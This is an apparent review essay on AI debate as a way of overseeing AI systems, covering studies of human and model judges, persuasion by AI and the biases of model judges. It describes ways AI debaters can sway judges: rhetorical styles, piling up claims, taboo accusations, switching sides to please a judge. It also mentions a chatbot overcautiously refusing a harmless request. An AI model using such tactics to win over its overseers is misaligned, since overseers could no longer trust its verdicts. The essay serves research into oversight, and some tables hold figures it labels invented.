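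This is the best support for delay as a defence against taboo framing, because time helped people respond to the quality of an argument they would have preferred to reject. But later research gives less reason to expect much from delay. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested people in several countries and found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed their answers to moral dilemmas. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer to a dilemma and then let them reconsider. Most of those who finally chose to save the larger number had already done so in their first answer.

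Thinking harder can also help people defend what they already believe. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined many experiments on news headlines and found that people who scored higher on analytical thinking more strongly favoured news that suited their politics. Knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin reacted to corrections in a similar way. So a juror who already thinks Ford's managers were monsters may use an extra hour of thought to find more reasons to think so.

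Extra time may work better if the judge spends it on the other side's case. In the experiment on incest, people with two minutes had a good argument to consider that went against their first reaction, but a juror alone with a first impression has no such argument. Each juror could write down the best argument for the side they are inclined to reject before the group's first vote, although this would need testing too.

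Delay can also make a judge look bad. Readers of Tetlock's story thought worse of the hospital administrator for deliberating over the money, and a judge who asks for a week to consider whether a company may price a life could look equally suspect. Courts and debate leagues could reduce the problem by requiring every judge to wait, so that observers wouldn't take the delay as a sign of the judge's character. Jurors already have some protection because they deliberate in private.

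### Headlines, dilemmas and two-sided arguments

None of the experiments on training, prompts, distance or delay described here asked people to hear two opponents and pick a winner.

| Method | What people judged | Opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos and games | Single headlines or posts | None |
| Inoculation against one claim | A claim about climate science, then a misleading attack on it | One on each side, but no reply |
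| Accuracy prompts | Single headlines, or links to share | None |
| Self-distancing | Their own future or an election | None |
| Delay | Moral dilemmas, or one argument about a taboo | None |

The experiment on climate science comes closest. Maertens and colleagues told some participants that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, and warned them about a misleading petition that suggested otherwise. The average estimate of how many scientists agree fell from 84 to 80 percent among people who saw only the petition, but rose from 85 to 92 percent among people who read the warning first. Part of this rise occurred because the warning included the figure, but the petition didn't undo it.

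Any debater who speaks first can do the same thing. A lawyer for a car company could tell jurors in the opening statement that the other side will accuse the company of putting a price on human life, and that regulators use such prices to decide which safety rules to adopt. If this works, jurors will already have an answer in mind when they hear the accusation. Because the method doesn't depend on which side is right, the lawyer could also use it against truthful testimony, by warning jurors that they will hear "emotional" testimony from a witness who is simply describing what happened to her.

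Training from a neutral source can also be lopsided. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one inoculation focused on accuracy slightly improved people's ability to spot false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but not false statements that supported climate action. A judge with this training would get better at catching one side's false claims but not the other's.

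The videos on emotional language have a similar gap. They prepare people for a speaker who makes a routine tradeoff sound monstrous, but not for one who uses neutral terms like "costs and benefits" to hide how bad a tradeoff is. Judges need examples of both, because a debater can win with a terrible position by describing it calmly.

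## AI debates judged by people

In an AI debate, a person hears two opponents and picks a winner. The training experiments had no human judges. Several studies have measured how often human judges pick the right winner.

### An opponent or a single adviser

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges to choose between two answers to questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. Two copies of an AI model, both given the whole story, argued for different answers over three rounds. In other sessions, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. Judges chose correctly in 88 percent of the debates and 78 percent of the single-model sessions. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60 percent right.

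The 2024 models are long out of date, but the reason an opponent helped may still hold. In a parallel test with AI judges, a more persuasive adviser led the judges to more wrong answers. When both debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debater defending the true answer gained more from the change.

To protect their judges, Khan and colleagues also gave them a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story, and told them to trust only those. They limited each speech to 150 words, and they trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who did best on a test. These protections suit questions that a passage in the story can settle, unlike disputes about values.

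*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks, before and after hearing either two AI debaters or one AI adviser.

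| Percent of judgments that were correct | Before a debate | After a debate | Before the adviser | After the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64 | 71 | 63 | 56 |
| Sceptical judges | 62 | 69 | 59 | 64 |
| All judges | 63 | 70 | 61 | 60 |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges more accurate, by about seven points. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, and among sceptics the difference between its effect and that of debate was small enough to be chance. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false claim to judges who had started out right, about half of whom gave up the correct answer.

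Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in the debate transcripts. Debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or appealed to empathy, which the researchers take as a sign that debate encourages reasoning from evidence. But they had given the debaters reference sources and asked for arguments with citations. They also had not trained the debating models to win, so those models had no chance to learn whether indignation would have worked better.

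### A style given to one side

In an October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues at Brown University staged AI debates about detective stories and gave only one side a particular rhetorical style. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had found most suspicious. The debaters set out the facts, made their accusations and then rebutted each other. They could not invent evidence.

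The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles. It could keep returning to the facts that the judge had heard first (anchoring), use technical jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or speak at much greater length. Sometimes the side with the truth got the style and sometimes the other side did. There were four stories, each with one plain debate and two versions of every combination of style and side:

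4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates

Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The side that spoke first won 66.9 percent of verdicts when it had the style and 49.7 percent when its opponent did. The average shift toward the side with the style was half of that gap, or 8.6 points, with a likely range of 2.9 to 14.2 points.

| Style | Judges | Shift toward the side using it, in points | Likely range | Judges who identified that side |
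|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Logical fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but each range includes zero, so the study can't show that any single style works. The longer speeches also contained one extra supporting reason, so the result for length doesn't measure style alone.

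The styles seem to have helped only the second speaker, whose share of verdicts rose from about 29 percent in the plain debates to 50 percent. The first speaker won 70.8 percent of verdicts in the plain debates, slightly more than when it had a style. This could be chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates, or the first speaker may have had little room to improve.

Judges in this study were right about half the time, whether or not either side used a style. They had one practice round, and the wrong answer was always a plausible suspect. They were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser went first may have been easier.

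### Noticing the style

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed biased argument and on which side. Of the 297 people who had judged a debate where one side used a style, 88 (30 percent) correctly named the side using it. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52 percent against 51), because the side using the style was telling the truth in half of the debates.

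This does not show that spotting manipulation protects a judge, because people answered the question after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased. Judges were also barely better than guessing at telling which debates contained bias (d′ of about 0.17). Forty-nine percent reported bias in the plain debates, where the researchers had put none, and 55 percent reported it in the others.

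People who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate followed it as often as those who didn't. People with experience judging or taking part in debates were not reliably more accurate.

Judges' focus seems to have mattered more. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence, such as the marks high heels had left in a carpet, were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Part of this gap arose because physical clues came up mostly in the two easier stories. Judges who cited physical evidence still sided with the styled debater about as often as others did. A ballot question about the evidence might therefore improve accuracy without making the style less effective.

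### What the detective stories leave out

Before showing people the debates in which one side used a style, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward that side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. An ordinary jargon-filled speech would therefore probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. But an AI system that learns by winning votes would also keep whatever swayed a judge, so the selected debates may be a fair sample of what training would produce.

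The opposing speeches stayed the same whether or not a debater used a style. A real opponent could have told the judge that the jargon added nothing, or that a long speech had made only two points. The study therefore measures how much a style sways judges when nobody objects to it, although supporters of debate hope that opponents will object.

None of the four styles was moral outrage. The closest tactic was one of the seven fallacies the speeches could use, which treats a minor fault as if it were as bad as a serious wrong. The researchers had also left out stories about serious crimes, to avoid upsetting participants, and a story about a missing briefcase gives little cause for outrage. Every debate also had to pass a quality check that included marks for respectful conduct, so a side that showed contempt for its opponent would probably have lost marks.

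### Persuasion when nobody answers

AI systems can already persuade people very effectively without expressing outrage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with the best human persuaders they could recruit, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters did, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. A separate experiment tested fundraising for Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to a canvasser gave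 about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts did no better than the others.

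This suggests that an AI debater rewarded for votes would learn to pile up claims before it learned to express outrage. A word limit like the one Khan and colleagues used would remove much of the advantage of piling up claims, but a debater needs only one sentence to say that no decent person would consider a proposal, so the limit could make outrage relatively more attractive. Nobody has tested this.

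The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months. This matters less for a debate judge, because the judge votes straight after the last speech.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also studied AI systems trying to persuade people one to one, with nobody arguing the other side. Arguments for falsehoods were as persuasive as arguments for the truth when people were unsure of the answer, and less persuasive only when people were already confident of the right one. In one experiment, arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human persuaders, which may mean that the truth's advantage shrinks as persuaders improve. In Khan and colleagues' debates, where an opponent could reply, the truth's advantage grew as debaters became more skilled. The comparison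 is rough because the tasks and judges differed, but it suggests that the truth's advantage depends a great deal on how well an opponent can reply.

### Whether people are good enough judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that debate may amplify a judge's good or bad tendencies. If a biased judge is willing to adjust, the debates could end up unbiased, because the honest debater will point out the bias. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, and the debates would get worse. Irving and Askell therefore suggest, only as an intuition, that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it.

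If they are right, choosing judges matters as much as improving debaters. The Brown study suggests that asking people about their experience or confidence is a poor way to choose judges, so debate organizers would have to test them. Khan and colleagues selected judges by how far they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. They ignored whether the answers were correct, because in real use nobody would have an answer key. This seems sensible for questions about a story, but it could backfire on a taboo subject. If 25 of 30 candidates share a taboo, choosing by agreement would tend to remove the five who don't.

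Training judges is similarly difficult, because a trainer can show people where they misread a story but not that they have given human dignity the wrong weight. Irving and Askell define the right answer to a question about values as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. A trainer can't observe it, but could at least check whether a judge's verdict changes when the same speeches come in a different order or the two sides swap tones.

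Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. In those cases, they think an AI system should recognize the disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They believe doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but this works less well for many taboo tradeoffs. Keeping the ban on paying kidney donors while people deliberate is also a decision, and some patients will die before the deliberation ends.

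### Replying to a taboo accusation

Debate protects a judge from a misleading speech only if the opponent can undo its effect, and a reply to taboo framing may strengthen that effect. For example, two debaters might argue over whether $1,000,000 would save more lives if spent on a transplant for a child named Johnny or on new hospital equipment. One correctly argues for the equipment, which would save four patients. Her opponent replies that no decent person sets a child's life against a budget, and she can defend her answer only by talking about Johnny and the budget again.

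The prediction that this would cost her votes is inferred from studies in which readers thought worse of Robert for deliberating and supporters lost trust in politicians who admitted a tradeoff on abortion. In those studies, no opponent had provoked Robert or the politicians into discussing the comparison, and nobody had to choose a winner.

The mathematical argument for debate doesn't settle the matter because, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, it treats judges as limited but free of error. If judges vote against anyone who makes a forbidden comparison, the honest debater may be unable to win despite having many true replies.

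The accused debater may not be at much of a disadvantage. She could describe the four patients instead of the budget, and according to Tetlock this kind of reframing often works. She could also tell the judge that her opponent has condemned her answer without disputing the number. Irving and Askell consider it legitimate for a debater to point out a judge's possible biases. In Berinsky's experiment on the death panel rumour, repeating the rumour to correct it did no visible harm. The accuser also takes a risk, because the judge may see the accusation as an attempt to avoid the question.

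The disadvantage probably depends on what the accused debater can say in reply. She can appeal to a sacred value of her own if she can point to other patients, but not if her case rests on money or convenience, even if that case is correct. A debater who argues that a $10 billion safety rule would prevent only one death can describe what else the money might do, but the people who would benefit are scattered and hard to picture.

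### An experiment that could decide it

In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that researchers should test how debate works on moral questions when the judges are biased. No published experiment seems to have measured yet how taboo framing affects human judges in a debate, or whether a reply undoes that effect.

An experiment would need questions that involve a taboo comparison but still have an answer, like the one about Johnny and the equipment. Judges would read a debate in which a speaker makes the comparison and her opponent attacks her for it. Some judges would see an ordinary criticism, such as a claim that she miscounted the patients, while others would see taboo framing. In each case, half the judges would see her answer the attack, and the other half would see her repeat her earlier evidence in the same number of words. A fifth group would read the debate without any attack.

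The result to look for is how many votes the reply wins back. These invented figures show a pattern that would support the inference:

| Percent of judges who choose the accused side | No attack | Attack, no reply | Attack and reply | Won back by the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary criticism | 60 | 45 | 57 | 12 points |
| Taboo framing | 60 | 45 | 48 | 3 points |

If replying to taboo framing won back as much support as replying to ordinary criticism, the inference would be wrong. If replying lost the debater more support, it would be better to ignore the accusation.

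The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two amounts won back, at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² = 784 judges

Five groups would need about 3,900 people, ten times as many as in the Brown study but fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

In an experiment on these tactics, the accuser should be right in half of the cases, for example because the hospital has hidden deaths that its plan would cause. Otherwise a judge who ignored all outrage would get a perfect score. Some judges should expect to explain their votes to strangers, since Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people express more outrage when they must answer to others. The speakers should write their own replies during the debate. Irving and Askell propose running experiments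 of this kind with people in every role, so a university could begin with students from its debate team, without training a model.

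## Language models as judges and debaters

Human judges are slow and expensive, so AI developers often have a language model choose the better of two answers, to test systems and to produce the feedback that trains them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a cheap model can make 19,500 comparisons for less than $7, while people would take about 100 days and cost about $82,000. A system trained by debate would probably get most of its verdicts from other models, so it matters what sways those models.

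### Emotional and plain versions of one argument

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether emotional wording makes an argument more convincing. They collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments, most of them from parliamentary debates. The arguments in each pair took the same side of an issue, but one was emotional and the other plain. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to arouse less feeling and the plain one to arouse more, keeping the claims the same. Five people compared the arguments in their original and rewritten forms. If the emotional argument won at first but lost after GPT-4o toned it down, emotion had helped it.

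People's choices stayed the same in 54 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, emotion hurt in 30 percent of comparisons and helped in 14 percent, perhaps because those topics call for factual evidence.

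Chen and Eger gave the same task to 11 language models. The models' choices stayed the same in roughly 48 to 68 percent of comparisons, and for most models emotion helped more often than it hurt, as it did for people overall. But the models were poor at predicting which arguments emotion would help. They scored between 0.32 and 0.49 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.33 and perfect agreement with people scores 1. People were hard to match because they disagreed with one another; all five gave the same answer in at most 16 percent of comparisons. Even so, a developer who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that a model could replace a human judge.

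The study combined all emotions into one measure, although Chen and Eger cite earlier work by Greschner and Klinger in which joy and pride made German arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Taboo framing relies on anger at an opponent, but no argument in these pairs condemned the other. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

### A defendant's plea before simulated jurors

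In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 newer models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. Each model played 12 jurors whose politics ranged from very conservative to very liberal. The jurors reached a verdict with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant justified the act, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design would give 480,000.

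A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The statement left a juror's verdict equally severe in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, it made verdicts harsher on average, though never by more than 0.6 of a point. Twelve people without legal training also judged 25 of the cases:

| Verdicts in 25 cases | Milder after the statement | Harsher | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
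|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 17% | 70% | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 6% | 78% | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 15% | 75% | +0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 76% | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 22% | 67% | +0.92 |

People who became harsher mostly said they took remorse as a sign of guilt, and some thought the defendant was performing. The models gave similar written reasons. One Claude Haiku 4.5 juror acquitted a defendant when there was no speech but convicted the same defendant when there was one, writing that a "charismatic speech" did not overcome the financial evidence of bribery.

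Wu also tested three features of each case. Statements that the lawyer rated as more emotional were associated with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models, and more remorseful statements were in fewer models. The strongest predictor was how well the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Wu scored each from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal) and multiplied the two scores, so a defendant likely to appeal to liberals (+3) has a fit of 12 with a strongly liberal juror (+4) and −12 with a strongly conservative one (−4). In most models, the statement helped the defendant more when the fit was better. The political leanings that a developer gives a model judge may therefore matter more than how emotional the statement is.

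When there was a statement, Wu's prompt told the juror to "especially consider the speech" and mentioned credibility and remorse. Wu removed these instructions when there was no statement, so they may explain part of the change. Some changes may also be random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The results suggest that a display of feeling can count against the speaker, but the defendants were asking for mercy and no opponent called anyone indecent, so an accuser's indignation may work differently.

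### How safety training might turn an accusation into evidence

Companies train chatbots not to help with or endorse harmful acts. A model trained this way might judge taboo framing poorly because it reacts to harmful-sounding words. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program has reacted to the word "kill" instead of the request. A judge could make the same mistake when a debater calls a hospital's budget "a price on children's lives".

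The mistake could also come from applying a reasonable rule in the wrong place. Suppose that 5 percent of the positions a model meets are harmful, and that in ordinary conversation people object to 40 percent of harmful positions and 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 positions, people would object to 20 harmful ones and about 48 harmless ones. An objection therefore raises the chance that a position is harmful from 5 percent to about 30 percent:

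20 ÷ (20 + 47.5) = 0.30

An opponent who wants to win a debate might object to 90 percent of harmful positions and 90 percent of harmless ones. The objection is then not evidence of harm, and the chance that the position is harmful is still 5 percent.

Training also affects how much risk a model accepts. Suppose it penalizes endorsing a harmful position five times as heavily as rejecting a harmless one. If p is the chance that a position is harmful, the model does best to reject the position when:

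5p > 1 − p

This holds whenever p is above about 17 percent. A judge that followed both rules would accept the position before the accusation, when p is 5 percent. After the accusation, it would wrongly put p at 30 percent and so reject the position.

This is a conjecture, and the figures are invented. The studies of emotional arguments and simulated jurors didn't vary safety training or include an accusation by an opponent. The best test would compare one model before and after safety training. Each version could judge the debates about Johnny and the hospital equipment that were proposed for human judges.

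Some indirect evidence suggests that models judge safety questions inconsistently. Feng and colleagues had 13 models score answers separately and also compare them side by side, then checked how often the two methods agreed. When the answers differed clearly in quality, 12 of the 13 models showed less agreement on safety questions than on any other kind. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the methods agreed 34 percent of the time on safety questions and 79 percent on factual ones. This could have a harmless explanation, such as several refusals earning the same score. But it means that a model's verdict on a question about harm can depend heavily on how someone asks for it.

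Safety training could make accusations of harm an easy tactic for a model debater, because it exposes the model to many examples of what raters condemn. The COVID-19 debates show no sign of this, but nobody had trained those models to win.

### Arguing against one's own leaning

Models have fairly stable leanings on moral questions, which could affect how well they argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues began with 300 questions that have no answer key, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and also reworded it, then dropped the questions on which any model changed its answer. On the remaining 145, the models followed consistent rules, such as always putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise.

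Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side after reading a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own leaning. In one case, a model that put duty ahead of retribution read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the judge would like after reading such a description, but rarely switched without one. So a debater that knows its judge holds a value sacred may well argue for that value, even if its own leaning is different.

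The models then debated one another in three rounds, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four did better when they argued for the side they already favored. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' leanings. When the same question came up again with different debaters, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side about 85 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues did not measure its views beforehand, but they think those views played a substantial role despite its instructions to be objective. If companies train their models to have similar values, a debater that argues for its own leaning is usually arguing for the judge's too.

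Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one supporting the model's own leaning and one opposing it. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's leaning as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort, as lying does for people, but they doubt that this carries over to AI.

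Carro and colleagues' results suggest that on taboo subjects, a debater assigned the position that model judges consider indecent may argue better than its opponent and still lose, although nobody has tested this directly. If a developer trains the system on these verdicts, the system will learn to give the winning answer, and people who read only that answer will never see the better argument.

Language models may not notice when they are losing a debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models and had each model privately bet on its chance of winning after every speech. The average bet rose from 73 percent after the first speech to 83 percent after the last, and in 62 percent of debates both sides ended with bets of at least 75 percent. Even when a model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance was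 exactly 50 percent, its bet rose to 57 percent. A model that grows more confident whatever its opponent says has little reason to change course when accused of something shameful, whereas a person usually sees the audience's reaction and can decide whether to answer.

### Telling the judge to ignore style

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model judge. In the same study, Prasad and Nguyen wrote a long prompt for a jury of models, telling each judge to disregard rhetorical flourishes and presentation. At each point of disagreement, the judge had to quote both sides exactly, examine the logic and evidence, and state who had won the point. It also had to consider each argument in its strongest form and stay neutral between valid but competing frameworks, meaning the standards by which each side wants the debate decided.

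Quoting both sides would help against taboo framing, because the judge would have to write down what the accuser offered in reply to the other side's evidence. But the prompt's instruction to be neutral applies only to "valid" frameworks. A debater who says that no decent person would weigh lives against money is claiming that the other side's framework is invalid. If the judge accepts this, the instruction no longer protects the other side. The prompt also tells the judge to consider how universal a principle is, which favours any taboo that nearly everyone shares.

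Prasad and Nguyen did not compare this prompt with a simpler one, so the study can't show whether the instruction to ignore rhetoric worked. The jury was unreliable even with that instruction, so they kept its verdicts out of their main findings. The six judges, two copies each of three models, were unanimous in only 38 percent of the 60 debates. The side opposing the motion won 72 percent, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions. The order in which the judges read the speeches may have contributed, because the judging prompt lists the opposing side's speech second in each round.

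Model judges can also apply an instruction too broadly. Chen and Eger tested one prompt with a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy. Given this prompt, two of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model, began to count emotion against an argument more often than in its favour. Chen and Eger suspect that these models treated emotion itself as a fallacy.

### The same speeches in a different order

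Feng and colleagues told their judges not to let the order of two answers affect the verdict, then showed them each pair in both orders. In a first test on 1,120 pairs, the two verdicts contradicted each other in 25 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for a small Qwen model and 76 percent for a small Llama model.

One test used answers written by a single model, so that they were close in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, contradicted itself on 25 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, and GPT-5 Chat did so on 44 percent. People's judgments conflicted on 33 percent of pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between them. The contradictions come partly from order and partly from randomness.

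A developer can reduce the effect of order by running every comparison twice, the second time in the opposite order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. This works for debates in which the two sides write their speeches at the same time. Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the second speaker replied to the first within each round, and the second speaker won significantly more often in all but one pairing of models. Swapping the speeches afterwards can't fix this, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

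Reversing the order of the arguments doesn't remove taboo framing, because the accusation appears in both orders. To test whether the framing sways the judge, a developer could have a model write an accusation of indecency for each side in turn. If the judge votes for whichever side makes the accusation, the developer should discard the verdict or send the debate to a person. Unlike a human judge, a model can judge both versions without remembering the first.

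How an argument reaches the judge matters too. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. One question asked which fallacy someone commits by answering an argument with sarcasm. Llama 4 Maverick chose "appeal to indignation", while another model chose "horse laugh", which means ridiculing an argument to avoid answering it. Each model either saw its own answer and the conflicting one side by side and chose between them, or received the conflicting answer from a user as an objection.

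The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came from a user. They were also easier to persuade when the user gave detailed reasons, even for a wrong answer. A casual remark such as "Are you sure?", followed by the other answer, swayed them more readily than a formal critique did. A model judge should therefore read both speeches together in one document. If the accusation comes last, as a message addressed to the judge, the model may defer to the accuser as it would to a user.

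### Fixed criteria and panels

Judges may also change their standards from one comparison to the next. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. Contradictions between verdicts on the same pair shown in opposite orders fell by 16.1 percent. Verdicts can also conflict across pairs, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11 percent.

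These figures measure only consistency, so a judge that voted against every price on a human life would score perfectly even when it was wrong. Criteria can also contain the taboo. If a judge lists "respects human dignity" as a criterion before a debate about kidney sales, each side can claim to meet it, and the judge still has to decide what dignity requires. A narrower criterion, such as "gives a reason why the comparison is wrong", would require the accuser to supply an argument.

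Combining several judges helps slightly. When Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three weaker models, the panel contradicted itself 13 percent less often than its best member on pairs that differed clearly in quality, and 4 percent less often on close ones. For a panel of stronger models, the reductions were 7 and 2 percent. Averaging removes errors that only one model makes, but not a taboo that every model on the panel learned from similar training.

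Letting the judges talk to one another first often made things worse. Feng and colleagues tested a system in which copies of one model play a critic, a psychologist and a scientist and discuss the answers before voting:

| Contradictory verdicts when the order changes | One judge | Judges who discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen model, clear differences | 13% | 33% |
| Smaller Qwen model, close answers | 39% | 65% |
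| Larger Qwen model, clear differences | 18% | 26% |
| Larger Qwen model, close answers | 65% | 52% |

One possible reason is that the most forceful copy persuades the others, but these figures can't show that. If so, an indignant judge would do more damage in a discussion than in an independent vote. Independent votes are the safer choice until someone tests this, and they cost less to run.

### Rewriting both speeches in neutral language

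Instead of having software detect and penalize outrage, a developer can have a model rewrite both speeches in the same calm tone before the judge reads them. Chen and Eger's study suggests that this is feasible. People who compared 50 of GPT-4o's calmer versions with the originals rated their similarity 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content. Other readers confirmed that the calmer versions aroused less feeling.

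The study doesn't show that rewriting makes verdicts more accurate, since the arguments had no correct winner. A calm version can also lose something the judge needs. A lawyer who says that managers "let him burn" is claiming that they knew about the danger, and a summary that mentions only "injuries in a fire" omits that claim. A high average similarity score could hide a few such omissions. The developer could have each debater check the rewrite of its own speech and restore any missing claim.

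Rewriting is also less effective against taboo framing than against an angry tone, because the taboo is part of what the speaker claims. Suppose a debater says that only a monster would weigh Johnny's life against a hospital budget. A neutral version would be that the hospital should not compare the cost of Johnny's transplant with other uses of the money. Removing the insult makes it easier for the judge to see that the speaker has given no reason, but a judge who shares the taboo may still vote for the speaker.

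## Software that detects outrage, and penalties for using it

Rewriting both speeches in neutral language changes only the judge's copy, so debaters can still express outrage. To discourage this, a developer could have software score the outrage in each speech and subtract points for it during training. The effect would depend on what the software classifies as outrage and how debaters adapt to the penalty.

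### How the software learns

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, usually after learning from examples that people have sorted. For their 2021 study of Twitter, Brady and colleagues trained one on 26,000 tweets about five public controversies. Labellers marked a tweet as outrage if the author seemed to be reacting to a breach of their own morals, felt something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted to punish them.

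Ten trained crowd workers, five liberal and five conservative, labelled each of the 16,000 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh. The reliability of their combined ratings was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Experts labelled the other 10,000 tweets. The program turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. A neural network then processes the words in order and classifies the tweet as expressing outrage or not.

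When Brady and colleagues tested the program on tweets not used in training, it agreed with the labels 75 percent of the time. About 44 percent of the tweets contained outrage, so a program that always answered "no outrage" would have been right 56 percent of the time. In another test, replacing one of eight experts with the software barely changed the group's reliability (0.87 against 0.88), though one weak rater has little effect on the reliability of a group of eight.

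Researchers often report a single number, the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of deserving items that the software flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect program scores 1. This one scored 0.71.

Brady and colleagues warn that their software may work less well on other topics or platforms. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of drop in performance using classifiers for five categories of moral concern, such as care or loyalty. They tested each classifier on tweets after training it on either other tweets or Reddit comments. They also gave the task to language models with only a prompt and no special training.

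| F1 score on tweets | Classifier trained on tweets | Classifier trained on Reddit | Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
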